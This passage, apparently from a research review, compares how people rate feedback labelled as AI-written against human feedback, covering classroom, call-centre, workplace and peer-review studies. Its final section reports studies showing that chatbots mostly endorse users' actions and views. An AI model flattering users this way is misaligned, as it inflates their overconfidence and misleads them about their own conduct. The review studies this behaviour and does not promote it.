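| Source | Acceptance: actual | Acceptance: guessed | Usefulness: actual | Usefulness: guessed | Fairness: actual | Fairness: guessed |
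|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 8.25 | 6.90 | 7.52 | 5.87 | 7.90 | 6.52 |
| Expert | 7.95 | 8.48 | 7.24 | 7.91 | 7.42 | 7.95 |
| Peer | 6.96 | 7.78 | 5.98 | 7.00 | 6.61 | 7.43 |

The LLM's comments had the highest ratings of all, while the comments that students believed to be the LLM's had the lowest.

The label penalty is probably smaller than the difference in acceptance between 8.25 and 6.90, because the two averages describe different comments. The published figures imply that people had written 45 of the 76 comments that students attributed to the LLM, including 24 from fellow students, whose comments were generally the weakest. If beliefs about the source had made no difference, those 76 comments would have averaged about 7.8 for acceptance. So roughly 0.5 of the 1.35-point difference comes from the mix of comments, and about 0.9 is associated with the belief that the LLM wrote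 them.

Jacobsen and colleagues also compared students who all received comments from the LLM. Those who thought a fellow student had written the comment rated it 1.22 points more useful than did those who correctly guessed the LLM (p = 0.015). Those who thought an expert had written it rated it 1.00 point more useful, though this difference just missed statistical significance. Deference to expertise doesn't seem to explain the higher ratings, since students rated comments from supposed peers about as highly as comments from supposed experts.

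### Disliking the feedback first

The students chose their own guesses, so the causation could also run the other way. A student who found a comment useless may have concluded that it came from a machine.

Suppose 100 people read the same comment, and half rate its usefulness 8 while the other half rate it 5. They form these opinions before thinking about the source, so the label has no effect on them. Then 10 of the 50 who like the comment guess that an AI wrote it, compared with 30 of the 50 who dislike it. The average ratings are:

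Guessed AI: (10 × 8 + 30 × 5) / 40 = 5.75

Guessed human: (40 × 8 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 7.00

This produces a difference of 1.25 points, about the size of the one in the experiment, without any label penalty.

Jacobsen and colleagues acknowledge that the influence could run in either direction, but argue that this isn't a problem when every comment comes from the LLM. Comparing only the LLM's comments does rule out differences between its writing and people's as the cause of the result, but a student who dislikes a comment may still guess that a machine wrote it for that reason. The researchers controlled for the quality of the comments, as rated by trained coders, but a student can dislike a comment that the coders thought excellent. Asking for the guess before the ratings doesn't solve the problem either, because the students had already read the comment.

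Guessing that feedback came from AI could be a form of source derogation. People who resent anonymous criticism can attribute it to a critic they already think little of. For example, a writer hurt by an anonymous review might decide that a chatbot wrote it because it seemed to miss the point. The students in this experiment had less reason to do this, because the mistakes in the learning goal weren't theirs. To test whether people do this when their own work is judged, a researcher would have to randomly assign them anonymous praise or criticism and see whether they attribute the criticism to a machine more often.

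The students' beliefs about the source had no detectable effect on how they used the comments. They carried out 52% of the LLM's suggestions, 45% of the experts' and 42% of their peers', and only the comments' coded quality significantly predicted how many they carried out. However, the students were instructed to use the suggestions in the feedback and not their own ideas, so those who complied would have had little opportunity to discount a comment they distrusted.

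### Labels assigned at random

Researchers can rule out this reverse causation by assigning the labels themselves. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Mertens and others in which messages from an AI were randomly labeled. Teachers found a message less credible, useful and fair when it was labeled as AI, and 73% preferred the message with a teacher's name on it. Explaining how an LLM produces its feedback didn't change their ratings.

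Disclosing the source after people have read the feedback has a similar effect. In a 2024 study by Nazaretsky and colleagues, students rated the same feedback lower once they learned that an AI had written it. Disclosure also lowered ratings of AI feedback in a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues. Students in that study gave their highest ratings to feedback that a person and an AI had produced together. People who rate the same feedback before and after learning its source may guess that the researchers expect a change, so studies that assign the labels at random provide stronger evidence.

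The size of the penalty for an AI label depends on what people are asked. *Quality counts?* reports an experiment in which 173 university students read feedback of high or low quality under different labels. They trusted the provider less when the label said LLM instead of educator, but they preferred the better feedback whatever the label, and quality mattered more to them than the label did. In *Human-Labeled Feedback Signals More Investment*, 282 American college students saw the same message labeled as coming from an AI or an instructor. The title suggests a possible reason for the penalty: people may value a comment less if nobody put effort into it.

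Feedback labeled as AI isn't always penalized. Jacobsen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kao and Reynolds in which language students did better on writing tasks when they believed their feedback came from an automated system rather than a teacher.

*Teacher peer or AI* (Weidlich, 2025) describes a field experiment in which 90 students received feedback from a teacher, a fellow student or an LLM without knowing which. They rated the teacher's feedback as less fair and harder to accept than the other two kinds. If the feedback had been labelled, the difference between the AI's and the teacher's ratings would therefore have reflected both the penalty for the AI label and whatever the students preferred about the AI's writing.

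### A teaching assistant who didn't exist

The label may also affect how hard people work. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (Morris and Maes, 2026) tested this with 148 people taking an online tutorial in creative coding (writing programs that draw pictures and animations). At four points in the tutorial, the LLM Claude Sonnet 4 commented on each person's code, mixing encouragement with corrections. One group received the comments after five seconds and another after 60 seconds, both labelled as an AI's. A third group also waited 60 seconds, but its comments were labelled as a human teaching assistant's.

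The delay matters because people normally take longer than software to give feedback. In this experiment, participants who saw the AI label wrote more complex programs when they had to wait for the comments. Researchers who compare an instant AI with a slower person could therefore mistake an effect of the delay for an effect of the feedback coming from a person.

The label did not significantly change how helpful participants found the feedback. Average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.09 for the instant AI, 4.21 for the delayed AI and 4.44 for the teaching assistant among participants who believed the assistant was real. These participants spent 28% longer on each part of the tutorial than those with the delayed AI (948 against 741 seconds, p = 0.013).

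That result didn't meet the stricter threshold of 0.01, which Morris and Maes had set in advance because they were testing five kinds of behaviour. *Same Feedback, Different Source*, an MIT Media Lab summary of the project, reports that users "invest significantly less effort in their work" with AI feedback, but doesn't mention the missed threshold.

The larger difficulty is that 23 of the 50 participants in the teaching assistant group didn't believe the assistant was human. These 23 wrote shorter and simpler programs than participants with the delayed AI, and 26% of them said they skimmed the feedback, compared with 7% to 10% in the other groups. Morris and Maes suggest that a human label people don't believe is worse than an honest AI label, perhaps because the exchange feels insincere.

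This may be true, but the researchers asked about belief only after the tutorial, so this study also has the problem of guessed sources. A participant who was bored or disliked the comments may have been more inclined to decide that no human had written them. The believers and non-believers had similar coding experience and similar attitudes to AI beforehand, which makes some explanations less likely, but their experience of the tutorial could still have shaped their belief.

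Leaving out the non-believers also undoes the random assignment. The published effect sizes suggest that believers worked about 0.61 standard deviations longer than participants with the delayed AI, and non-believers about 0.70 shorter. With the two groups combined, the difference is roughly zero, so being told that a person wrote the comments seems to have made no difference to average working time, even if it helped those who believed it.

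People also don't always ignore a machine that they rate poorly. PsyPost describes research in which teachers rated an AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague at grading students' work. Yet when the AI graded too harshly, they deferred to it more than to a person who made the same mistake. The AI was grading the students' work, not the teachers' own, so the result is weak evidence about how people react when criticism hurts their pride.

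### Corrections at a call centre

*The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (Tong, Jia and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative workplace experiment on the AI label from before chatbots became common. The participants were 265 new employees at an Asian financial company who telephoned people with overdue loans. For a month, each employee received a daily email that listed mistakes from the previous day's calls and suggested better wording. Either an AI system or an experienced manager had found the mistakes. The email named either the AI or a manager as its author, and the company chose this label at random, regardless of who had done the work.

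The table shows how much money each group collected per employee per day, in the local currency.

| Who wrote the feedback | Labelled as AI | Labelled as manager | Loss with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 11,212 | 11,882 | 5.6% |
| Manager | 9,994 | 10,489 | 4.7% |

Employees collected 12.9% more when the AI had written their feedback, averaged over both labels, and 5.4% less when the label said AI, averaged over both authors. An ordinary experiment with truthful labels would have compared 11,212 with 10,489 and found a 6.9% advantage for the AI. It would not have shown that the label cancelled almost half the benefit of the better feedback.

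All the feedback was corrective, so there is no favourable condition for calculating a derogation gap. But the AI's emails listed about 24 mistakes each and the managers' about 11. If people resented criticism more when they thought it came from a machine, the AI label should have caused a larger loss for the longer lists. The loss was only slightly larger, at 5.6% against 4.7%. This is a rough test, because the AI also offered more suggestions for each mistake, and employees may mind corrections less when they are more useful, even if there are more of them.

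In a survey at the end of the month, employees reported much more trust in the quality of feedback the AI had written, whatever the label said, even though it contained twice as many criticisms. This also fits poorly with the idea that people simply distrust whoever criticizes them. The AI label lowered their trust, but only by about a sixth as much as the AI's authorship raised it.

The label also made employees more afraid of losing their jobs to an AI, which has little to do with criticism. Tong and colleagues found suggestive evidence that this fear, along with lower trust, reduced how much employees learned. The label did no significant harm to those who had been at the company for at least four months, perhaps because they felt more secure. An employee who fears replacement might resent even a compliment from the AI, because a system that can recognize a good call may soon be able to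 make one.

### Two penalties hidden in one

Because the coding tutorial mixed encouragement with correction, any measured penalty for the AI label would combine the penalties on praise and criticism. Suppose people rate such a message one point lower when an AI's name is on it, and that praise and criticism contribute equally to the rating. The same one-point drop would result if people took 1.0 point off both, 0.4 off the praise and 1.6 off the criticism, or the reverse. The second case would be strong distinctive derogation. In the third, criticism would lower the machine's rating less than it lowers a person's.

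Some evidence suggests that people also rate kind words lower when they are labeled as AI-written. Morris and Maes cite an experiment by Rubin and colleagues in which people found identical empathic replies less empathic with that label. Sympathy is closer to praise than to criticism, though not the same as praise. If the label lowers ratings of compliments as much as it seems to lower ratings of sympathy, a machine's low rating after criticism may have little or nothing to do with the criticism.

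## Negative feedback from an AI and from a person

Hein, Cecil and Lermer (2024), in *Acceptance and motivational effect of AI-driven feedback in the workplace*, measured the penalties on AI praise and AI criticism separately in two studies, which had different results. Other researchers have studied only criticism, or what people remember and do after receiving it. Their results also seem to conflict, but partly because they measured different things. For example, someone may dislike an AI critic and believe its criticism, but not act on it.

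### Opinions of the critic

Hein and colleagues asked people to imagine being an employee who receives positive or negative feedback on an important task from either a human supervisor or an AI. The descriptions gave few details about the feedback or the AI because the researchers were looking for general effects. They preregistered the first study, which had 263 participants, about half of them students. The second study repeated the first with 449 people, nearly all of whom had jobs and were studying part-time.

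Participants rated whether the feedback was accurate, whether it made them want to perform better, whether they accepted the AI or supervisor as a source of feedback, and whether they would ask that source for more. The table shows how the AI's average ratings differed from the supervisor's, and the source-by-valence interaction. A negative interaction means the gap between ratings of praise and criticism was narrower for the AI.

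| Rating (1–7) | First study: AI minus supervisor | First study: interaction | Replication: AI minus supervisor | Replication: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the feedback | −0.36 | −0.88 | −0.47 | +0.07 |
| Motivation to perform better | −0.48 | −1.27 | −0.49 | −0.01 |
| Acceptance of the source | −0.83 | −1.25 | −0.94 | −0.12 |
| Intention to ask for more feedback | −1.66 | −0.81 | −1.90 | −0.08 |

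Acceptance of the source comes closest to measuring source derogation. In the first study, the figures imply that participants accepted the AI about 0.2 points less than the supervisor after criticism and about 1.5 points less after praise. The interaction of −1.25 therefore arose almost entirely because people gave the AI so little credit for praising them, as Yalcin and colleagues found with customers, and doesn't show that people forgive an AI for criticizing them.

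The interaction nearly disappeared in the replication. People accepted the AI nearly a point less than the supervisor after both praise and criticism, which suggests a penalty for the AI label itself. The 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −0.5 to +0.3, so any distinctive derogation is unlikely to be much larger than 0.3 points, at least for imagined feedback.

The two interactions differ by more than chance would easily explain. Hein and colleagues point out that the AI seemed more distant than the supervisor in both studies, and more so in the first. But the difference in distance fell only from 0.5 points in the first study to 0.3 in the replication, which seems too small a drop to make such a large effect disappear.

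The exclusions may partly explain why the replication didn't find the first study's effect. The researchers left out 55 people who hadn't perceived the feedback as positive or negative in the way intended. The group that the AI praised was the smallest, with 97 people compared with 114 to 122 in each of the others. If some of the people left out thought that praise from an AI wasn't really positive, excluding them would have hidden the effect. But groups this uneven can also arise by chance.

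Participants thought the AI was colder than the supervisor but about equally competent, although the measure of competence wasn't very reliable. Their lower opinion of the AI therefore doesn't seem to come from a belief that it judges work badly. Hein and colleagues expect stronger effects in real workplaces, where feedback can affect people's view of themselves. In this study the feedback was about an imaginary employee, so participants had little reason to defend themselves, which is a serious limitation for a study of derogation.

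Wang, Long and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-Machine Comparative Study on Employee Motivation for Performance Improvement*, criticized people for work they had actually done. (This is not the group that ran the MTurk qualification experiment.) They carried out four experiments in China, and the last two included ratings of fairness:

- In the third experiment, 150 employees answered three questions in what they believed was a contest of vocational skills. After a wait of about 20 minutes, they received an email saying that they had done worse than 82% of participants.
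- In the fourth, 160 employees played the part of managers at a paint company and completed two tasks. Experimenters scored the answers and sent comments on particular strengths and weaknesses through a chat website. But they gave everyone the same total, 61.95 out of 100, and again said that it was below 82% of participants.

The feedback came under the name of either Wang Liang, a human assessor, or Xiao Ai, an AI assistant. People rated it as fairer when it came under the AI's name, by 5.31 to 4.84 in the third experiment and 6.14 to 5.74 in the fourth. Both differences were barely significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.046). The gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points is close to the one Choi and Chao found after a lost bonus dispute. However, nobody in these experiments received praise, so the AI might have seemed fairer by the same margin if the feedback had been positive.

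Hein and colleagues' participants didn't favour the AI after criticism, but they were answering a different question. An employee can believe that an AI is impartial and still not want one as a supervisor.

### Believing the criticism

The AI label lowered people's opinion of the message less than their opinion of the source. In the replication by Hein and colleagues, the label lowered ratings of the feedback's accuracy by 0.47 points, acceptance of the source by 0.94, and willingness to ask for more feedback by 1.90. They conclude that researchers should distinguish reactions to one message from reactions to an AI in the role of feedback provider, and suggest that the role may raise worries about surveillance and replacement.

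The first study's figures imply that participants found criticism about equally accurate from the AI and the supervisor. In the replication, they found it less accurate from the AI. But none of the participants had done the work being criticized, so they couldn't judge whether the criticism was right. Their ratings could only reflect how much they trusted each source in general.

The Chinese participants, who did have work to compare with the criticism, rated it about equally accurate whether it came from a person or an AI. In the third experiment, the ratings were 3.78 for the human assessor and 3.80 for the AI. In the fourth, they were 5.33 and 5.48. The specific comments in the fourth experiment may explain why people believed the feedback so much more, although the two experiments also differed in other ways. If so, referring to what people wrote does more to make them believe criticism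 than having it come from a person rather than an AI.

Wang and colleagues also asked participants how much they attributed the feedback to internal causes, such as their own effort, and to external causes, such as difficult questions. People criticized by the AI attributed the criticism to themselves more than people criticized by the human assessor did, which is the opposite of self-serving attribution. But they didn't attribute it any less to external causes. In the third experiment, they rated those causes slightly higher (3.92 against 3.60), a difference that could be chance.

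Hein and colleagues offer a different explanation for how readily people accept feedback: social distance, or how remote a person feels from the source. Participants indicated this distance by choosing one of seven pictures of two circles, which ranged from completely separate to largely overlapping. On a scale where 7 was the most distant, the AI scored 6.3 and the supervisor 5.8 in the first study, and 6.0 and 5.7 in the second. This difference statistically accounted for 0.31 points of the AI's lower accuracy rating in the first study and 0.19 in the second.

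That is weak evidence that distance causes people to reject feedback. Participants chose the circles after reading the feedback, so thinking it was wrong may have made some of them feel more distant. The supervisor's scores also show that participants felt remote from both the AI and the supervisor. The supervisor was imaginary and therefore a stranger too, whereas real employees may know their supervisor well enough to feel much closer or to hold a grudge.

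### Wanting to improve

The Chinese experiments mainly tested whether criticism makes people want to do better. Participants rated how much they wanted to improve their performance and reach higher goals.

In the first experiment, 128 people imagined working as sales representatives in a call centre. A sales manager or an AI system, both called Xiao Ai, told them, "Your work performance is below the departmental average". In the second, 160 employees imagined they had just joined a company, but they answered a real test question. Two minutes later, they were told that they had done worse than 80% of their colleagues.

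From the second experiment on, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to either an objective task involving facts and numbers, such as forecasting sales, or a subjective task calling for personal judgement, such as settling a conflict between co-workers. The table gives average motivation on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Task | Human critic | AI critic | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
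| First | Imagined sales calls | 4.94 | 5.49 | +0.55 |
| Second | Objective | 4.60 | 5.71 | +1.11 |
| Second | Subjective | 6.13 | 5.63 | −0.50 |
| Third | Objective | 4.35 | 5.60 | +1.25 |
| Third | Subjective | 4.92 | 4.57 | −0.35 |
| Fourth | Objective | 5.09 | 6.19 | +1.10 |
| Fourth | Subjective | 6.43 | 5.95 | −0.48 |

Wang and colleagues report that criticism from an AI was more motivating than criticism from a person in all four experiments. In the last three, that result averages a large advantage for the AI on objective tasks and a smaller disadvantage on subjective ones. A company whose employees mostly deal with people could find that criticism from a person motivates them more.

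The overall advantage is also the less secure of the two findings. It is between 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations in each experiment. (Wang and colleagues report 0.46 and 0.44 for the second and third, but the averages they report give about 0.32 and 0.35.) The four p-values are between 0.019 and 0.048. If the true effects were as large as those observed, four experiments of this size would all reach significance only about one time in nine. The evidence that the advantage depends on the type of task is much stronger (p < 0.001 in each experiment), although the human critic's advantage on subjective tasks in the third experiment could be chance (p = 0.085).

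Wang and colleagues explain the limit by what each critic is good at. In their account, people trust an AI to judge a sales forecast because it can process a lot of data, and trust a person to judge how someone handles a quarrel. If so, the AI's criticism should have seemed more accurate on objective tasks and the person's on subjective ones, but the third and fourth experiments tested this and found no sign of it.

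The averages suggest another reading. In the second experiment, changing the task changed people's motivation by only 0.1 points when the critic was an AI, but by 1.5 points when it was a person. In the fourth, the changes were 0.2 and 1.3 points. So in these two experiments, we need to explain why people are so little motivated by a person's opinion of their arithmetic, more than why they doubt an AI's opinion of their tact. The third experiment doesn't fit this reading, because the task made more difference to the AI's results than to the person's.

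European employees gave different answers. In both of Hein and colleagues' studies, they rated feedback from the AI about half a point less motivating on average than feedback from a person. The first study's figures imply that criticism, considered separately, was very slightly more motivating when it came from the AI, but in the replication it was less motivating.

In a Hungarian study, *Source matters, AI anxiety less so*, Marót, Palcsó and Szabó (2026) found a much larger disadvantage for AI. They asked 192 employees to imagine a performance review. Everyone read the same text, which described the employee as "strong in meeting deadlines and completing administrative tasks" and included a request to pay more attention to joint discussions and communication. The only difference was how the supervisor was said to have produced it.

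| Rating (1–7) | Supervisor wrote it | Supervisor wrote it, AI refined it | AI wrote it, supervisor checked it | AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to correct the mistake | 6.02 | 5.56 | 5.18 | 4.43 |
| Work motivation | 4.79 | 4.68 | 4.30 | 3.66 |
| Likelihood of taking questions to the supervisor | 5.31 | 4.82 | 4.57 | 3.43 |
| Relationship with the supervisor | 4.69 | 4.22 | 3.98 | 3.23 |
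| Dwelling on the feedback | 3.64 | 3.48 | 3.20 | 3.45 |

The review always mixed praise with one criticism, so these results measure the penalty for the AI label and not a reaction to criticism. People expected to dwell on the feedback about equally in every condition, so there is no sign that its criticism upset them more when it came from an AI.

The participants may have been judging the supervisor rather than the AI. In the last column, the supervisor had passed on an AI's text without changing it, and several of the questions were about the supervisor. An employee could think the text was good and still resent a boss for not making the effort to write it. The middle columns support this, because participants viewed the relationship significantly more favorably when the supervisor had at least checked the AI's draft.

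The size of these differences is also uncertain. Only 64% of participants could correctly say how the feedback had been produced. The differences were generally larger among those who could, so the full-sample results may understate the effect of the label. But Marót and colleagues warn that such a conspicuous label may have encouraged people to react more strongly than they would at work.

The Hungarian and Chinese results may differ partly because of what the feedback criticized. The Hungarian feedback concerned joint discussions and communication, which are subjective tasks, and on such tasks the Chinese participants were also more motivated by feedback from a person. But their difference was at most half a point, compared with more than a point in Hungary. The rest may come from the supervisor's apparent laziness, the mixture of praise and criticism, or differences between the countries.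 No experiment has yet varied these separately.

### Remembering and acting on it

The first Chinese experiment borrowed its setting from the call centre that Tong and colleagues studied. People who imagined being sales representatives said that an AI's criticism motivated them more than a manager's, but the real employees had collected less money when their corrections were attributed to an AI. The comparison isn't exact, because the real employees also had a job to lose. Still, it is a good reason not to treat stated motivation as a substitute for behaviour, since it is easy to say that one wants to improve.

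Turel (2025), in *To learn or not learn from AI?*, tested recall, which is harder to exaggerate, in four preregistered experiments with 1,766 people in total. Participants received new insights through positive or negative feedback from either an AI or a person. After negative feedback, they recalled the insights better if the source was an AI, but the source made no difference when the feedback was positive.

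Turel's study also showed a source-by-valence interaction, but in memory rather than opinion. People tend to forget criticism that threatens their self-image more readily than praise, a bias called mnemic neglect. Turel's participants showed this bias with an AI critic too, but they remembered more of its criticism than of a person's. The difference between AI and human sources therefore came from criticism, whereas in Hein and colleagues' first study it came from praise.

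Despite the better memory, Turel found that lower self-esteem and greater anger helped explain the effects of negative feedback from the AI. This counts against the simplest version of the view that people treat machines as impartial tools, which implies that criticism from software should hurt no more than a reading from a measuring device.

Remembering an AI's feedback doesn't mean that people thought well of the AI. They can remember a remark because it infuriated or surprised them. Turel concludes that AI is likely to teach better than human peers or experts, or at least no worse. This is reasonable for recall after one piece of feedback. But a good teacher also needs students who come back, and in both of Hein and colleagues' studies, the AI did worst on people's willingness to ask for more feedback.

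People can also retaliate against the critic. Hein and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Yam and others in which people retaliated more against a robot that criticized them when it was made to seem human. The study suggests that some people want to get even with a machine that criticizes them. But it didn't compare robots with people or criticism with praise, so it can't show whether people retaliate less against machines than against humans.

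### Reviewers reviewed by an AI

At the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, an AI tool commented on volunteer experts' reviews of submitted papers. It looked for vague or unprofessional remarks in reviews the experts had already handed in and suggested improvements, which they were free to ignore.

The AI's comments were mild. When one reviewer wrote that a paper seemed unsuitable for the conference, the AI asked why. In another comment, it called the reviewer's suggestion helpful before asking for more.

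Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received AI comments on their reviews. The reviewers thought the comments were relevant but questioned how much substance they had. They welcomed help with clarity and resisted comments that challenged their authority to judge a paper. This resistance comes close to resenting a critic for presuming to criticize, whatever the quality of the criticism.

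The conference organizers had also run a randomized trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, 43% of which received suggestions. According to Chen and colleagues, reviewers revised about a quarter of the reviews, and the revised ones were clearer and more informative. The other reviewers may have left their reviews unchanged because they resented the AI, but they were also unpaid, short of time and not required to revise. Some may have been right that the comment wasn't worth acting on.

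None of this shows that the reviewers would have reacted better to a person, because the trial didn't assign any of them a human critic. Experts asked to justify their judgement might well resent it from a colleague too. The feedback also wasn't presented as coming only from an AI. In the example that Chen and colleagues reproduce, the conference's associate program chair sent the email and introduced the suggestions with the words "We generated".

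## How users judge chatbots that disagree with them

Chatbots built on LLMs usually take the user's side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models with people who gave advice on the same everyday problems. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned in about 87% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 39% for people, according to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

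A chatbot that doesn't agree with a user can act as a critic even when it isn't grading their work. If someone asks whether they were right to exclude their sister from a party and the chatbot says no, it has criticized their conduct. A chatbot that argues with a user's politics also criticizes their judgement, though less personally.

Some ratings researchers collect after such conversations are better signs of source derogation than others. Ratings of trust, objectivity and bias are opinions of the chatbot. A quality rating is about the reply, so a low one may only mean that the user disagrees with what it said. A user who doesn't want to return may think little of the chatbot or may just not have enjoyed the conversation.

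### Hearing that you were in the wrong

Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined having written one of four posts on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all four posts, but participants didn't know that. In one post, a man had shared the news of his wife's pregnancy at a Christmas gathering hosted by his brother, whose wife had miscarried three weeks earlier.

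Participants read a reply that either cleared or condemned them. The condemning reply told the expectant father that his actions were poorly thought out, and that such insensitivity was probably why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The first experiment also varied the reply's style, and the second varied whether it supposedly came from an AI or a person.

In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with OpenAI's GPT-4o over eight rounds. Hidden instructions told one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest what to do unless the user asked about a specific action.

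The table shows how much higher each rating was after agreement than after criticism. The first experiment's figures are for replies in an impersonal style, and the second's appear to be for replies labeled as AI. Performance trust covers whether the adviser seems capable and dependable, and moral trust covers qualities such as integrity and goodwill.

| Rating | Style experiment | Source experiment | Live chat |
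|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply (1–7) | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to return (1–7) | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Performance trust (0–7) | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust (0–7) | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Feeling in the right (1–7) | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends (1–7) | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, so chatbots do face a modest derogation gap. The published percentages imply that the critical chatbot in the live chat still averaged about 5.1 for quality and 4.7 for users' willingness to return. None of the traits Cheng and colleagues measured, including personality and how often people used AI, significantly changed the gap.

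Participants derogated the chatbot that criticized them, but they also seem to have accepted much of its criticism. In the style experiment, they rated how right they had been at about 3.3 out of 7 after reading the condemning reply, compared with 5.3 after the approving one. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the rest.

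This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that people rate a critic lower because they think it made a mistake, since someone the critic has convinced has little reason to think it unreliable. But these are averages, so the lower ratings could have come mainly from participants who weren't convinced.

That explanation fits the live chat better. Cheng and colleagues chose ambiguous conflicts, in which both sides had a case, and the critical chatbot had to condemn the user whatever the user said. A user who gives a good excuse and is condemned again can reasonably conclude that the chatbot is a poor judge. The agreeing version was just as inflexible, but its users had less reason to notice. It also endorsed people's actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did, so the critical version was the less familiar of the two.

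Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so none of the three experiments had a neutral condition to show how much of the gap came from criticism.

### The same reply from a person

The source experiment is unusually close to the full design because it had favourable and unfavourable verdicts and a human comparison arm. Its 801 participants read the same impersonal, AI-written replies, but half were told that another person had written them.

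Participants rated the adviser and its reply higher on all four measures when the adviser was labeled human. The label added 0.64 points for quality, 0.67 for willingness to return, 0.56 for performance trust and 1.09 for moral trust. Moral trust rose most, perhaps because it includes goodwill, which people may doubt that any software has, even when its advice is kind.

These differences are evidence that the label lowers ratings, but not that it lowers them more when the source is critical. Cheng and colleagues describe the label's effect on these ratings as general, and they mention no source-by-valence interaction for these ratings in the article itself.

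That isn't strong evidence that the interaction is zero. Judging by the published confidence interval for quality, the interaction would have to be at least about 0.7 points for an experiment of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The AI's whole derogation gap for quality was 0.90 points, so the experiment could have missed a considerable difference, in either direction, between how much people mark down AI critics and human ones.

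Participants thought less of the AI as an adviser, but the reply influenced them about as much whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a person. Based on the figures, agreement raised their sense of being in the right by about 1.55 points under the AI label and 1.51 points under the human label. The label also made little difference to the reply's effect on their willingness to make amends.

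Two weaknesses remain. The participants were defending somebody else's behaviour, as in Hein and colleagues' workplace studies, so they may have felt little need to protect their self-image. Some may have doubted that a person had written such impersonal prose, as many did in Morris and Maes's coding tutorial, and that doubt would have made the human and AI conditions more alike.

### Which chatbot seems biased

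Cheng and colleagues also looked for mentions of objectivity in what participants wrote about the AI. About 7% of those it agreed with called it objective, neutral or unbiased, as did 8% of those it criticized. This suggests that flattery didn't make the AI seem less impartial. The count is little help in measuring derogation, because it covered only compliments and would have missed a participant who accused the critical AI of prejudice.

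*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) directly measured perceived bias in three experiments where 3,285 people discussed politics with chatbots. Participants viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. They also preferred the agreeing chatbots and chose them more often.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a first experiment with 1,083 participants, most of whom discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their views, and another talked to one instructed to question their views and open them up to alternatives. A third group used GPT-4o without special instructions, and a fourth talked to it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used the newer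 GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants were right, in a sense, to call a chatbot biased when it had instructions to challenge whatever its user believed. But the agreeing chatbot had equally clear instructions to take a side, and participants didn't penalize it for that. The difference between the two ratings is therefore more informative than the challenging chatbot's low rating.

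Distrust of a chatbot that disagrees still doesn't prove that anyone was protecting their self-image. Like the confident essay writer, a voter who is sure that gun control saves lives has some reason to distrust a chatbot that denies it. Unlike criticism of an essay, political disagreement may also make a chatbot look like a supporter of the opposing party.

Conversations with the challenging chatbots nevertheless made participants' attitudes less extreme and less certain. As in the experiments on personal quarrels, people thought worse of a critic that had influenced them. However, Rathje and colleagues did not compare the chatbots with human critics, and people readily accuse each other of political bias too. The work also hadn't been peer reviewed when Hedrih wrote about it in January 2026.

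### Tone or helpfulness

Users might rate a disagreeing chatbot lower because it is unpleasant or because it is less useful. The style experiment helps separate these explanations. Half of its 804 participants read replies in the impersonal style, and the other half read versions written like messages from a close friend. The friendly critic told the expectant father that it wanted to be honest with him, "as a friend would", and ended by saying he would handle things better next time.

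The preprint's estimates imply the following effects.

| Rating | Gap, impersonal replies | Gap, friendly replies | Effect of friendliness on the critical reply | Effect of friendliness on the agreeing reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | 0.22 | +0.26 | −0.16 |
| Willingness to return | 0.83 | 0.26 | +0.23 | −0.34 |
| Performance trust | 0.47 | 0.09 | +0.16 | −0.22 |
| Moral trust | 0.61 | −0.02 | +0.41 | −0.22 |

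Friendliness narrowed the gap in every rating between the chatbot that disagreed with users and the one that agreed, and it eliminated the gap in moral trust. It did so partly by raising the critic's ratings and partly by lowering those of the chatbot that agreed. In the *Science* article, only the change in moral trust remained statistically significant after correction for the number of ratings, so the other changes are suggestive.

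The friendly critic was about as convincing as the impersonal one. Agreement made people feel more in the right by 2.07 points when the replies were impersonal and 2.00 when they were friendly. So it seems possible to convince people that they behaved badly without losing much of their trust. But the friendly reply was also milder, since it left out the remark about why the sister-in-law wasn't close to the family and said that the father probably hadn't meant to upset anyone. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a warmer tone from that of less hurtful criticism.

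Tone also can't explain the whole gap in the live chat, because the critic was told to be polite and empathic. The gap might even have been larger after a clearer rebuke. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), most participants could tell whether a political chatbot had agreed with them, but its disagreement seems to have been harder to recognize. The researchers suggest that its respectful tone made it sound less opposed to participants' views.

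There is less evidence that the critical chatbots were unhelpful. In the live chat, the critical version mentioned the other person in the quarrel more often. It also did much more to explain how that person might see things, which the agreeing version did in fewer than 10% of its replies. The critical version was more useful to a user who wanted to understand the quarrel, though a user who wanted comfort may sincerely have found it less helpful.

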